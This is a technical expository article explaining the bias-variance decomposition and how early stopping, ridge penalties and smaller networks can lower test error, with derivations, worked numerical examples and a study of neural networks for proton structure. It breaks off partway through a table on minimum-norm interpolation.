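# The bias-variance trade-off as an explanation for why under-fitting a neural network can improve generalisation

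## What the bias-variance explanation says

The bias-variance trade-off is a principle in statistics and machine learning about how closely a model should fit its training data. A model that fits very closely picks up noise in its particular sample along with the real pattern, so training it on a different sample would noticeably change its predictions. Statisticians call this sensitivity variance. A model that fits loosely gives steadier predictions but misses part of the pattern, and what it misses on average is its bias. On the classical view, error on new data is lowest somewhere in between. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces the idea back to at least 1952, and *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) popularised it among neural network researchers. It remains the usual explanation for why a network sometimes predicts new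 data better when it is kept from fitting its training data as closely as it could.

### Training error, test error and under-fitting

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights, and an optimiser changes them in small steps to lower the training error, which is the average error on a set of examples labelled with the correct answers. Test error is the average error on new examples from the same source. *Machine Learning*, a review for particle physicists (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), illustrates the difference with a detector. A simulator produces energy readings, each labelled "electron" or "proton". The network trains on one batch, and the physicists then check it on another. Error on the second batch is often higher, and a large gap is a sign of overfitting.

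An input rarely determines its label completely. Two particles of different kinds can produce the same reading, and measured quantities contain measurement error. If f(x) is the true average label at input x, an actual label is y = f(x) + ε, where ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ². Under squared error, no predictor can have an expected test error below σ², because ε cannot be predicted from x. But a flexible enough network can reduce its training error below σ², and even to zero, by fitting the noise in each training label. New examples have new noise, so fitting the training noise does not help the network predict them.

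Under-fitting here means leaving training error above the lowest level the network and optimiser could reach. An under-fitted network in this sense may predict better or worse than a fully fitted one, although many textbooks use the word only for models too crude to be useful. There are three common ways to under-fit a network.

- **Use a smaller network.** This removes functions from the repertoire, so some patterns (and some noise) become impossible to represent.
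- **Add a penalty.** The full repertoire stays available, but the quantity to minimise now includes a cost. The commonest is the ridge penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights; a larger λ keeps the fit looser.
- **Stop early.** Network and training objective stay as they were, and the optimiser simply halts before training error reaches its minimum.

Early stopping, penalties and small networks under-fit in different ways. The final weights under early stopping depend on the starting weights and the optimiser's path, which is not true of a penalty with a single best solution. A small network may reach its lowest possible training error and still under-fit compared with a larger one. All three methods lead to higher training error, and the bias-variance explanation is one account of why any of them might lower test error.

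### The decomposition, line by line

Fix one input x. Let h be the prediction at x of a network trained on a random training set, and let m be the average of h over all the training sets that might have turned up. Let y be a fresh label at x. E stands for an average over everything random. Start by splitting the error at the true value f:

y − h = (y − f) + (f − h)

Square both sides and average:

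E[(y − h)²] = E[(y − f)²] + 2 E[(y − f)(f − h)] + E[(f − h)²]

The first term is σ², the label noise. The middle one vanishes. The fresh label's noise has nothing to do with the training set, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and y − f averages zero. Now split what remains at the mean prediction m:

f − h = (f − m) + (m − h)

E[(f − h)²] = (f − m)² + 2 (f − m) E[m − h] + E[(m − h)²]

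Here f − m is a fixed number, the same whichever training set came up, so it moves outside the average. What it multiplies is E[m − h], the average distance of h from its own average, which is zero by definition. The second cross term therefore vanishes too, and the result is

expected test error = σ² + (m − f)² + E[(h − m)²]

or noise plus squared bias plus variance. Geman and colleagues give the same two-step argument. Averaging over test inputs x then yields the figure for the whole task. Biases of opposite sign at different inputs do not cancel in that last average, since the squaring comes first.

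The derivation holds for any predictor with finite variance, not just neural networks. It requires squared error; *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) notes that classification has analogous ideas but no single three-term identity. The derivation also requires a fresh test label, which explains why training error underestimates a model's error on new data. If y were one of the training labels, fitting would have pulled h towards it, and the first cross term would be negative. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017) give the size of the effect in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*. Compared with error on fresh labels at the same inputs, training error is too low by (2/n) times the sum, over the n training examples, of the covariance between each label and its own prediction. For ordinary least squares with p coefficients, this comes to 2σ²p/n. With 10 coefficients and 100 examples, training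 error is therefore too low by a fifth of the noise variance.

### What the average runs over

Training a network once produces one learned function, h. Bias and variance are defined over the predictions that would result from different training sets of the same size and, if the starting weights are random, from different starting weights. The explanation therefore concerns expected error, and under-fitting may still hurt on a particular sample.

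Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, distinguish two meanings of "other training sets". In random design, every draw has new inputs and new labels. In fixed design, the inputs stay the same and only the labels are redrawn. The choice affects how much of the error counts as variance, because some of the variation in h comes from which inputs are in the training set. Random design counts that variation as variance. Fixed design has only one set of inputs, so the same variation becomes part of the bias. Averaged over possible input sets, squared bias is higher in fixed design by exactly the amount that variance is lower, and the total error is the same.

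Bias and variance also depend on where the test inputs lie. Much of classical statistics holds the training inputs fixed and tests at those same inputs, whereas machine learning almost always tests at new ones. For least squares, Rosset and Tibshirani prove that testing at new inputs never lowers either bias or variance. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, attribute much of the disagreement in the theoretical literature on large models to inconsistent definitions of bias and variance. Some studies hold the training inputs fixed, while others average over random initial weights in a way that gives the bias of an ensemble of networks rather than that of a single network.

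### A worked example: shrinking an average

The smallest case in which the explanation can be checked by hand has one unknown number, μ, and n noisy measurements of it, each with variance σ². The sample average is right on average and has variance σ²/n. Suppose the estimator multiplies it by a factor c between 0 and 1. The mean of the new estimate is cμ, so its bias is (c − 1)μ. Its variance is c²σ²/n. Leaving out the noise in any future measurement, which c cannot affect, the expected squared error is

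(1 − c)²μ² + c²σ²/n

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives −2(1 − c)μ² + 2cσ²/n = 0, and hence

c = μ² / (μ² + σ²/n)

With μ = 1 and σ²/n = 0.5 the best factor is 2/3:

| c | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full fit) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 2/3 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0 (ignore the data) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

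This is under-fitting in the sense defined above. The sample average is the single number that fits the measurements best, and multiplying it by c raises the training error by (1 − c)² times the square of the average. A ridge penalty produces the same shrinkage, with c = n/(n + λ) when the objective is the sum of squared errors plus λ times the squared estimate. Early stopping does too, because gradient descent that starts from zero and takes small steps raises c gradually from 0 towards 1.

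The second row shows why a little shrinkage helps. Reducing c by a small amount δ adds squared bias of only δ²μ², but removes about 2δσ²/n of variance. For small enough δ, the reduction in variance is always larger than the added squared bias. In this example, some under-fitting is therefore always best if there is any noise, though the best amount can be too small to matter. With a hundred times as much data, σ²/n is 0.005, the best c is 0.995, and the improvement over the full fit is half of one per cent.

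The formula for c contains μ, the unknown quantity being estimated. If μ were 2 instead of 1, the factor 2/3 would give an error of 0.67, worse than the 0.50 of the plain average. *Non-parametric shrinkage mean estimation for quadratic loss functions with unknown covariance matrices* (2012) addresses this problem in many dimensions by estimating the shrinkage coefficients from the data. In some problems, the best factor doesn't depend on anything unknown. *Linear shrinkage of sample covariance matrix or matrices under elliptical distributions* (2023) multiplies the usual unbiased estimate of a *variance* by a factor β. For normally distributed data, the best β is (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is always below 1 and depends only on n. Neural networks are more like the harder case of estimating μ, and practitioners usually choose the amount of under-fitting by trial, using a validation set, a batch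 of examples kept apart from both the training and the test data.

### What the explanation predicts

Compare a tight fit with a looser one on the same task. The noise term is the same for both, so it drops out of the comparison:

test error saved by the looser fit = variance removed − squared bias added

Under-fitting helps as long as the variance removed exceeds the squared bias added. Taken alone, that is arithmetic and no experiment could refute it. The explanation gets its content from the claim about *how* the saving arises, namely that loosening the fit does lower variance, at a cost in bias, and that this accounts for the improvement. Several findings would count against that:

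- The looser fit has lower test error, but predictions vary just as much from one training set to the next. The gain then came through bias.
- Test error falls by more than the whole variance of the tight fit. Variance cannot go below zero, so 0.50 was the most that any amount of shrinking could have saved through variance in the example above.
- The gain persists at full size where little variance is left to remove, for instance with a very large training set, or after averaging the predictions of many networks trained on separate samples. Such averaging cuts variance and leaves bias alone.
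- Fitting more tightly, or with a larger network, lowers bias and variance together. There would then be nothing to trade, and the best amount of under-fitting might be zero.

### An identity and a separate claim

That last possibility is often overlooked because two different statements have nearly the same name. The bias-variance decomposition is an identity stating that error always equals noise plus squared bias plus variance. The bias-variance trade-off is the further claim that when either bias or variance falls, the other must rise. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) proves the decomposition for any estimator, but then calls the trade-off "a fundamental identity of squared-error prediction". The trade-off is not an identity. Lower bias would force higher variance if total error were constant, but nothing holds it constant. Neal calls a universal trade-off "a mere hypothesis", and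 Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, warns against confusing the decomposition with the trade-off.

The hypothesis can be proved in some cases. The Cramér–Rao inequality states that an estimator's variance is at least (1 + B′)²/F, where B′ is the rate at which its bias changes with the true value and F measures how much information the data carry about that value. For the shrunken average, B′ is c − 1, and with normally distributed noise F is n/σ². The bound is therefore c²σ²/n, which is exactly the variance of the shrunken average, so no estimator with the same bias function can have a lower variance.

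Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, examine a stronger claim, that pushing bias towards zero forces variance to grow out of proportion. This is true when estimating an unknown curve observed through noise, though not when estimating a single mean, since the plain average has no bias and a finite variance. Two curves can differ at one point but produce almost indistinguishable data. A low-bias estimator must give different answers for the two on average, and it can do so only by reacting strongly to tiny differences in the data, which gives it high variance. They conclude that no method escapes this, and *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023) adds that over-parameterised models do not overcome it. The same work finds that the trade-off does not always hold when estimating a long list of numbers,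 most of them zero.

On a given task, a network may be well above a lower bound of this kind, in which case bias and variance can be reduced at the same time. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls "trade-off" a misnomer for this reason. One of Wilson's examples is a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It matched or outperformed both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial on three regression problems, across training sets of different sizes. This is evidence against the idea that flexible models must have high variance. However, choosing the penalty's strength may still involve a trade-off, and the penalty is itself a form of under-fitting.

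Curth describes a case that is harder to explain by the bias-variance trade-off. A k-nearest-neighbour predictor averages the labels of the k training examples closest to the test input. With k = 1 it fits every training label exactly, and a larger k loosens the fit. On simulated data with 100 training examples and five inputs, moving from k = 1 towards k = 10 lowered both bias and variance at new test inputs, so the looser fit helped without trading one for the other. An intermediate k was best even when the labels had no noise, because the single nearest example may lie some way to one side of the test input, while the average position of several neighbours can be closer to it. This conclusion depends on how bias and variance are defined, however. Curth's calculation holds the training inputs fixed, so error caused by where the nearest neighbour happens to fall counts as bias. If the training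 inputs were redrawn at random, some of that error, probably most, would count as variance, and the trade-off would explain part of the improvement.

### Networks with more parameters than examples

A model is over-parameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit every training example. It interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including the noise. An over-parameterised model doesn't have to interpolate, since a trainer can stop training long before it does. Wilson points out that many language models are large but not over-parameterised, because their training sets are so big.

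The classical account gives good reason to expect that interpolation, or fitting every training label exactly, will harm generalisation. In least squares with fixed inputs, the variance averaged over those inputs is σ²p/n, which is proportional to the number of coefficients p. When p reaches n, the model interpolates and its variance equals the noise variance, σ². This suggests that adding more coefficients would make predictions even worse. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a standard textbook that both Wilson and Curth quote, says that a model with zero training error is overfit and will usually do badly on new data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) still presents the U-shaped curve of test error against complexity as the classical prediction.

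Neural networks in practice have not matched this explanation. Rocks and Mehta note that image-recognition networks can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, yet networks of this kind predict well after training to zero error on real labels. As a model grows, test error may fall, rise and then fall again, a pattern known as double descent. Researchers use the term benign overfitting for cases where fitting noisy labels exactly does little harm. *Deep learning* (2021) describes this as an apparent contradiction of accepted statistical wisdom.

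The apparent contradiction concerns only the trade-off, as the decomposition holds for these networks like any others. It casts doubt on the trade-off in two ways. If variance falls as networks grow, choosing a smaller network is a poor way to reduce it. And if fitting the noise adds little error at new inputs, stopping before the network fits it has little benefit. The first can be true without the second, so the largest network might be the best choice and still do better with early stopping.

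Benign overfitting cannot occur when a model is tested at its training inputs. An interpolating model of any size or design returns the old label at those inputs. Curth shows that its bias there is therefore zero, its variance is σ², and its expected error against a fresh label is 2σ², twice the unavoidable minimum. Fitting noise exactly can be harmless only at inputs outside the training set, where the model may vary smoothly between the training points.

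## Where the explanation can be proved: early stopping and ridge penalties in linear regression

In linear regression, we can calculate the bias and variance of a half-trained model at every step of training. The model predicts with a weighted sum of input features, and least squares picks the weights with the lowest squared error on the training set. A formula gives those weights directly, but we can also find them by gradient descent, the method people use to train neural networks. If we stop gradient descent early, the model behaves like a set of shrunken averages, one for each direction in the data, each with its own trade-off between bias and variance.

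### Each direction has its own speed

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, assume that the features are independent. Feature i has mean zero and variance σᵢ², so σᵢ is its typical size, and its true weight is θᵢ. σ² without a subscript is still the variance of the label noise. The weights start at zero, and each step of gradient descent moves them a little in the direction that lowers training error fastest.

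With many more examples than features, the features are almost uncorrelated in the training set as well, and the weights hardly affect one another. A single step then changes weight i by

wᵢ ← wᵢ + ησᵢ²(ŵᵢ − wᵢ)

where η is the step size and ŵᵢ is the least-squares weight, which training would eventually reach. Each step closes a fraction ησᵢ² of the remaining gap. After t steps a fraction (1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ of the gap is left, and since the weight started at zero,

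wᵢ = cᵢŵᵢ, with cᵢ = 1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ

A feature ten times as large therefore takes about a hundredth as many steps to fit. Real features are usually correlated, but rotating the coordinates can always give uncorrelated combinations of them. These combinations are the "directions" of the data, and the same formula applies to each.

The risk follows from two facts about ŵᵢ. It is right on average, and its variance is σ²/(nσᵢ²), because a feature that barely varies gives little information about its weight. An error in weight i also matters more for predictions when the feature is large, so its contribution to test error is σᵢ² times the squared error in the weight. Together these give

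contribution of direction i = σᵢ²θᵢ²(1 − ησᵢ²)²ᵗ + (σ²/n)(1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)ᵗ)²

The left-hand term is squared bias, which falls from σᵢ²θᵢ² to zero as training continues. The right-hand term is variance, which rises from zero to σ²/n. The expected test error is the sum of both terms over all directions, plus σ².

This is the formula for the shrunken average again, with cᵢ as the shrinking factor and σᵢ²θᵢ² in place of μ². The best factor is σᵢ²θᵢ²/(σᵢ²θᵢ² + σ²/n), which is below 1 whenever there is noise, so the best time to stop for each direction comes before convergence. There is also a single stopping time that gives a lower total error than convergence, because late in training every cᵢ is only slightly below 1, and that small amount of shrinkage reduces the error in every direction.

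Stopping early can reduce the expected error by at most the total variance at convergence, which is approximately dσ²/n for d features, n examples and noise variance σ². With 10 features and 1,000 examples, that is one per cent of the noise variance. The approximation requires d to be much smaller than n, so under-fitting can improve generalisation only slightly in the setting where the explanation is easiest to prove.

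Heckel and Yilmaz prove that, with high probability, a model trained on a single random training set has a risk close to the value given by the formula. Their error bound grows when the features have very different scales, and it includes a term of order σ²√d/n, which is small compared with the total variance only if there are many features. With few features, the formula is better interpreted as the average risk over training sets than as a prediction of the risk for one of them.

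### Two features, two trade-offs

Their illustration has two features. The strong feature has scale 1 and true weight 1.5, the weak feature has scale 0.15 and true weight 10, and the step size is 0.05 for both. The two features matter equally for prediction, since σᵢ²θᵢ² is 2.25 for each, but a step closes 5 per cent of the gap for the strong feature and about 0.11 per cent for the weak one. With σ²/n set to 1.5, the excess error (test error above the unavoidable σ²) is as follows.

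| Step | Strong feature | Weak feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.50 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 2.16 | 3.06 |
| 100 | 1.48 | 1.81 | 3.30 |
| 814 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 2.40 |
| Convergence | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The strong feature's error is lowest at step 18, when its weight has covered 60 per cent of the distance to the least-squares value. By step 100, training has fitted nearly all of the noise in that direction but has hardly begun to fit the weak feature, so the total error has risen. The total then falls as the weak feature's bias disappears, reaches its minimum near step 814, and rises again towards 3.00.

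Researchers call this epoch-wise double descent, an epoch being one pass through the training data. An earlier conjecture was that longer training makes the model effectively more complex, and so produces double descent for the same reason that enlarging a network does. Heckel and Yilmaz instead explain it as the sum of several ordinary U-shaped curves with minima at different training steps. Their explanation does not require over-parameterisation. The example has two weights and a large training set, and the classical trade-off holds in each direction throughout.

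In this example, stopping as soon as the test error begins to rise, near step 20, gives an excess error of 3.06, which is slightly worse than training to convergence. Early stopping helps here only if training continues past that rise.

The best single stopping time, step 814, is too late for the strong feature, which by then has the full variance of a finished fit. The whole improvement comes from the weak feature. If each feature could stop at its own best step, the total would be 1.80, so a single stopping time achieves only half of the possible improvement. Heckel and Yilmaz show that giving each feature its own step size can achieve the rest. Raising the weak feature's step size from 0.05 to about 2.2 makes both features reach their best point at around step 18, and the double descent disappears. The right step sizes depend on the unknown true weights, so Heckel and Yilmaz suggest tuning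 them in practice, as they did for the layers of two convolutional networks.

These numbers show the shape of the curve rather than the size of a typical gain. With 100 examples, σ²/n = 1.5 would mean a noise variance of 150, and the best stopping time would lower total test error from 153.0 to 152.4.

### Some ridge penalty always beats least squares

The corresponding result for penalties is older. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, were concerned with industrial data whose features were strongly correlated, so that some directions had very little variation and least squares gave wildly unstable weights. Their remedy was the ridge penalty. Added to the mean squared error, it multiplies the least-squares weight in direction i by

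cᵢ = sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ)

where sᵢ is the variance of the training inputs along that direction. Strong directions keep almost all of their weight and weak ones lose most of it.

By their existence theorem, some positive penalty always gives a lower expected squared error in the weights than least squares does. The proof works as it did for the shrunken average. As λ increases from zero, total variance falls immediately, while squared bias has zero slope at first. They also prove that the error keeps falling at least until λ reaches σ²/(nα²), where α is the largest true weight along any direction. The same argument covers prediction error, because its squared bias also has zero slope at λ = 0 while its variance is already falling.

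The theorem assumes that the linear model is correct and that the noise has mean zero, equal variance for every example and no correlation between examples. It also assumes that the inputs are fixed and determine every weight uniquely, which rules out models with more weights than examples (where the best penalty can behave differently). The noise doesn't have to be normally distributed.

In the two-feature example, improvement is certain for penalties up to λ = 0.015. The best penalty is slightly larger, about 0.0165, and reduces the excess error from 3.00 to 2.35. A single penalty, like a single stopping time, is a compromise between directions. Hoerl and Kennard also considered a separate penalty for each direction, for which the best value is σ²/(nαᵢ²), where αᵢ is the true weight along direction i. Using these penalties here would reduce the excess error to 1.80, the same as with separate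 step sizes.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to choose λ. The best value depends on the unknown true weights and shrinks towards zero as those weights grow. Hoerl and Kennard acknowledge that without an upper limit on the size of the weights, no fixed penalty could be sure to improve on least squares. They reply that real weights are never unlimited, and that anyone analysing real data knows something about what sizes are plausible. That is reasonable for a chemical process with ten measured inputs, but plausible sizes are harder to judge for the weights inside a neural network.

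*Finite-Sample Risk Approximation and Risk-Consistent Tuning for Generalized Ridge Estimation* (2025) extends the result beyond linear models. It proves that, across a broad class of nonlinear models, a small enough ridge penalty improves on maximum likelihood, the general method of which least squares is a special case. The improvement is in an approximation to the mean squared error that is accurate for large samples. Such approximations usually rely on there being a single best setting of the parameters, but swapping two hidden units in a neural network changes its parameters without changing its function, so the result can't be assumed to hold for deep learning.

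### Matching a stopping time to a penalty

Early stopping and ridge both multiply the least-squares weights by factors between 0 and 1, shrinking weak directions more than strong ones. Researchers have known of this similarity for decades. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) traces early stopping to 1974 in applied mathematics and 1989 in neural networks, and gives one of the most precise comparisons with ridge.

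When the step size is very small, the effect of early stopping depends on the training time T, which is the number of steps times the step size. The shrinking factor for early stopping is then 1 − exp(−Tsᵢ). No choice of λ makes this equal to ridge's sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) in every direction, but λ = 1/T makes the two factors close. The paper's main theorem is that, with λ = 1/T, the risk of early stopping is at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge at every stopping time.

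The proof compares the two methods one direction at a time. The fraction of the weight still missing is exp(−x) under early stopping and 1/(1 + x) under ridge, where x = Tsᵢ. Since exp(−x) is never larger than 1/(1 + x), early stopping never has more bias than ridge. But its shrinking factor can be up to 1.2985 times ridge's, so its variance can be up to 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times as high. At matched settings, early stopping therefore always fits the training data more closely, and any disadvantage relative to ridge comes from variance.

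The bound needs no assumptions about the features and holds for any sample size. It covers errors in the estimated weights and in predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, which matter most in machine learning, Ali and colleagues prove it only on average over true weights that favour no direction. They leave open whether it holds for every fixed set of true weights. Under the same averaging, with each method at its best setting, the risk of early stopping is between 1 and 1.22 times that of ridge. In simulations with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was at most 1.22 anywhere along the path and only 1.004 between the two methods' minimum risks.

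The two-feature example shows that a constant-factor bound still leaves room for a difference in kind:

| Stop at step | Matching λ | Early stopping | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.11 | 3.06 | 3.12 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 3.30 | 2.94 |
| 814 | 0.025 | 2.40 | 2.39 |

As the ridge penalty weakens, the excess error falls steadily to its minimum of 2.35 and then rises to 3.00. There is no double descent because ridge moves from one direction to the next more gradually than early stopping does. To take a direction from 10 per cent fitted to 90 per cent, λ must fall by a factor of 81, whereas training time must grow by a factor of only 22. The variances of the two features differ by a factor of 44. Early stopping has therefore nearly fitted the strong feature before it makes much progress on the weak one, but ridge is still fitting the strong feature when it starts fitting the weak one.

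Ali and colleagues show that a penalty can reproduce an early-stopped model exactly, but unlike a ridge penalty, its strength varies by direction and equals sᵢ/(exp(Tsᵢ) − 1). This is close to 1/T, the matching ridge penalty, in weak directions and practically zero in strong ones. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) confirms this numerically with a method that infers the penalty from the trained weights. Solving the regression again with the inferred penalty gave the same weights as stopping at step 500.

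Whether early stopping or ridge is better depends on where the signal lies. If the true weights are equally likely to point in any direction, ridge with the right λ has the lowest possible average risk, which is why the ratio above can't be less than 1. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) likewise finds that, with many features, ridge with the best penalty can be nearly as efficient as any method could be, while early stopping at the best time cannot. The subtitle of *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025) states the opposite, that implicit regularisation (the kind that comes from the training procedure) dominates explicit regularisation. One known weakness of ridge is consistent with this. When most of the signal is in strong directions, ridge still shrinks them by a fraction of about λ/sᵢ, an unnecessary bias that early stopping removes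 exponentially fast. The disagreement matters little for the explanation of under-fitting, because both methods gain by accepting some bias in exchange for a larger reduction in variance. They differ in how well they distribute that bias across directions.

Early stopping has a clear computational advantage over ridge. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*, point out that one training run passes through every amount of under-fitting, whereas ridge generally requires solving a new problem for each λ.

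### Choosing when to stop

A proof that some stopping time is better than training to convergence is of limited use without a way to find that time. Two well-known solutions are for kernel models, which predict by combining the training labels according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. A kernel model is equivalent to linear regression on a very large, sometimes infinite, set of features, so the direction-by-direction analysis still applies.

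*On Early Stopping in Gradient Descent Learning* (Yao, Rosasco and Caponnetto, 2007) compares two runs of gradient descent from the same starting point. One run uses the actual training sample. The other is imaginary and follows the gradient of the true expected error, as though the sample were infinite. The imaginary run approaches the true function, while the real one usually approaches a function that fits the sample exactly but has large errors elsewhere. The runs are close together at first and separate as training continues. Yao and colleagues call the distance from the imaginary run to the true function "bias" and the gap between the runs "variance". These play the same roles as the terms of the exact decomposition, though they are not quite the same quantities.

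Balancing upper bounds on bias and variance gives a stopping time. With n examples and a constant step size, training should stop after about n^(1/(2r+2)) steps, where r measures how smooth the true function is relative to the kernel. For r = 1, that means 10 steps with 10,000 examples and 20 steps with 160,000. More data therefore justifies longer training, as expected if stopping is meant to limit variance. A smoother function needs fewer steps. Yao and colleagues point out one drawback, which is that the error the rule guarantees falls more slowly with more data than the best possible method's would. Another drawback is that the rule depends on r, which is a property of the unknown function.

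Raskutti and colleagues replaced this with a rule that uses the data. In a slightly simplified form, the rule depends on N, the number of directions that training has fitted. Each direction adds Tsᵢ to N, up to a maximum of 1, where sᵢ is now the strength of the kernel along that direction in the training inputs. The variance is roughly σ²N/n, and the squared bias is at most about a constant times 1/T, provided the true function is no rougher than the kernel allows for. As training continues, N can only grow and 1/T can only fall, so the rule is to stop just before σ²N/n exceeds 1/(4e²T), or about 1/(30T).

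Their theorem gives an upper bound on the error that falls steadily until the stopping time. At that point, the error is within a constant factor of the lowest that any method could guarantee for several common classes of function. Afterwards, the expected error is at least σ²N/(4n), a lower bound that rises as training continues. This shows that over-training does harm in this setting and that the harm comes from variance. However, the lower bound concerns errors at the training inputs, where any model that interpolates the data reproduces the noise.

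Raskutti and colleagues tested the rule on a simple V-shaped function with noise of variance 1. With 100 examples, the error reached its minimum within about 20 steps and then increased. Over 10,000 repetitions at each sample size, the rule did better than holding out half of the data as a validation set once there were more than 50 examples. It also beat a standard formula for estimating risk from the training data. The test somewhat favoured the rule, because holding out half of a small sample leaves little data for training and the function was known to suit the kernel. The rule also needs an estimate of the noise variance, σ². Raskutti and colleagues grant that a validation set, which most people who train neural networks use, may be safer when the assumptions are wrong.

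A simpler idea, which statisticians call the minimum discrepancy principle, is to stop when training error has fallen to about σ². Past that point the model must be fitting noise, since even the true function has an average squared error of σ² on the training labels. *Early stopping and polynomial smoothing in regression with reproducing kernels* (Averyanov, 2020) develops a rule from this idea and proves that it too achieves the best possible rates for several types of kernel without a validation set.

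### A current use: the structure of the proton

Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2026), in *The proton structure one mode at a time*, applied this analysis to the neural networks that particle physicists use to estimate how a proton's momentum is divided among its quarks and gluons. Experiments can measure only combinations of these distributions, and many different curves fit the measurements equally well. The choice among them must therefore depend on something other than the data, and Chiefa and colleagues wanted to know how much of it is due to the training procedure.

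They generated 2,968 artificial measurements from a known set of distributions, so they could check the answers, and trained 120 copies of a small network with 763 weights. They described training using the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's prediction at another. The kernel changed only slowly after an early phase. Holding it constant turns training into a linear problem, in which each direction (or "mode") has its own speed and the shrinking factor has the same exponential form as in least squares.

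The speeds at which the modes were fitted covered about 14 orders of magnitude. The calculation had fitted 8 modes by epoch 50, 17 by epoch 700 and 30 by epoch 20,000, out of roughly 106. Those 30 were enough to recover the true distributions to within the estimated uncertainties, and up to that point the calculation agreed well with the trained networks. When Chiefa and colleagues continued the calculation to epoch 10 million, the estimates became much worse for every type of quark and for the gluon. The data barely constrain most of the slow modes, so fitting them adds a lot of noise and little signal.

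This is good evidence that the mechanism from linear regression can operate in a neural network that people use in practice. The network had fewer weights than data points, so over-parameterisation played no part. But training stopped at epoch 20,000, and the deterioration at epoch 10 million was only predicted from the frozen kernel. Chiefa and colleagues also used one draw of the measurement noise for all 120 copies and counted the resulting shift as bias. Under the usual definition, which averages over new training sets, that shift would be variance, so the case for variance is stronger than their division of the error suggests.

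### What the proofs rely on

If the labels contain no noise (σ² = 0), the variance term in the risk formula vanishes, leaving only bias, so stopping early no longer helps. The guaranteed range for the ridge penalty also shrinks to zero. This holds only when there are many more examples than features, so that the choice of training inputs hardly affects the result. Otherwise, that choice can create variance even without label noise. Heckel and Yilmaz trained a two-layer network on noise-free labels from a linear function and still saw test error fall, rise and fall again.

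The gradient of squared error is a linear function of the weights, which is why each step closes a constant fraction of the gap and why the directions don't interfere. Other losses need different arguments. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) links early-stopped training to explicit penalties more generally, but with looser bounds. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that early stopping also helps in logistic regression, a standard model for classification.

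The assumption of fixed features separates these models most clearly from neural networks. In linear regression and kernel models, the directions and their speeds are fixed before training begins, but a network's directions change as its hidden layers train. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* describes the exception of extremely wide networks with the usual scaling, where the weights barely move and the kernel stays constant. Practical networks often work far from that limit. Heckel and Yilmaz prove a bound for a two-layer network that has the same form as their regression formula, a sum of falling and rising terms. The required width grows as the tenth power of the number of examples, so 100 examples would need 10²⁰ hidden units before counting any other factors. They note that one could improve the exponent, but the result is also only an upper bound, so the true error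 need not follow the same curve.

The proton study shows that changing the size of the starting weights can be enough to break the assumption. With ordinary starting weights, the kernel at the start of training predicted the later course of the fit surprisingly well. When Chiefa and colleagues started the same network from much smaller weights, the training error stayed almost level for thousands of epochs and then dropped suddenly. During the drop, much of the kernel's spectrum grew by several orders of magnitude. A formula that gives each direction one constant speed from the start cannot describe such a run.

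## Why fitting every training example need not mean high variance

Most proofs for linear regression assume many more examples than weights. Only one setting of the weights then fits best, and its variance grows with each added weight. Many neural networks have more weights than training examples, and many settings of those weights fit every label exactly. Some of these exact fits vary sharply between the training points, while others stay nearly flat. The variance of a model that fits every training example therefore depends on which exact fit the training procedure reaches.

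### The smallest weights that fit

Suppose a linear model has more weights than training examples. Gradient descent that starts from zero converges to the minimum-norm solution, which is the exact fit whose squared weights have the smallest sum. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. Every gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the weights, so the weights always remain such a combination, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit with that form. Ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty λ falls to zero.

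A single training example is enough to see how small weights limit variance. Let the input x have 100 independent features, each with mean zero and variance 1, and let y be its label. The minimum-norm weights are

w = xy/‖x‖²

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared features, about 100. At the training input the prediction is exactly y, noise included. At a new input x₀ it is y multiplied by (x₀·x)/‖x‖². Two random inputs have little in common, so this factor is typically about 0.1 in size and is as often negative as positive. Squaring it gives 0.01, so label noise of variance σ² adds only about σ²/100 to the error of a new prediction. The same small factor applies to the signal, however, and the model misses about 99 per cent of it.

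### Bias and variance on both sides of the peak

Hastie and colleagues worked out the general case for isotropic features, meaning features that are uncorrelated and equally variable. Let γ = p/n be the number of weights per example, and let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, which is also the variance of the signal. As n and p grow with γ fixed, the minimum-norm solution has

| | Squared bias | Variance |
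|---|---|---|
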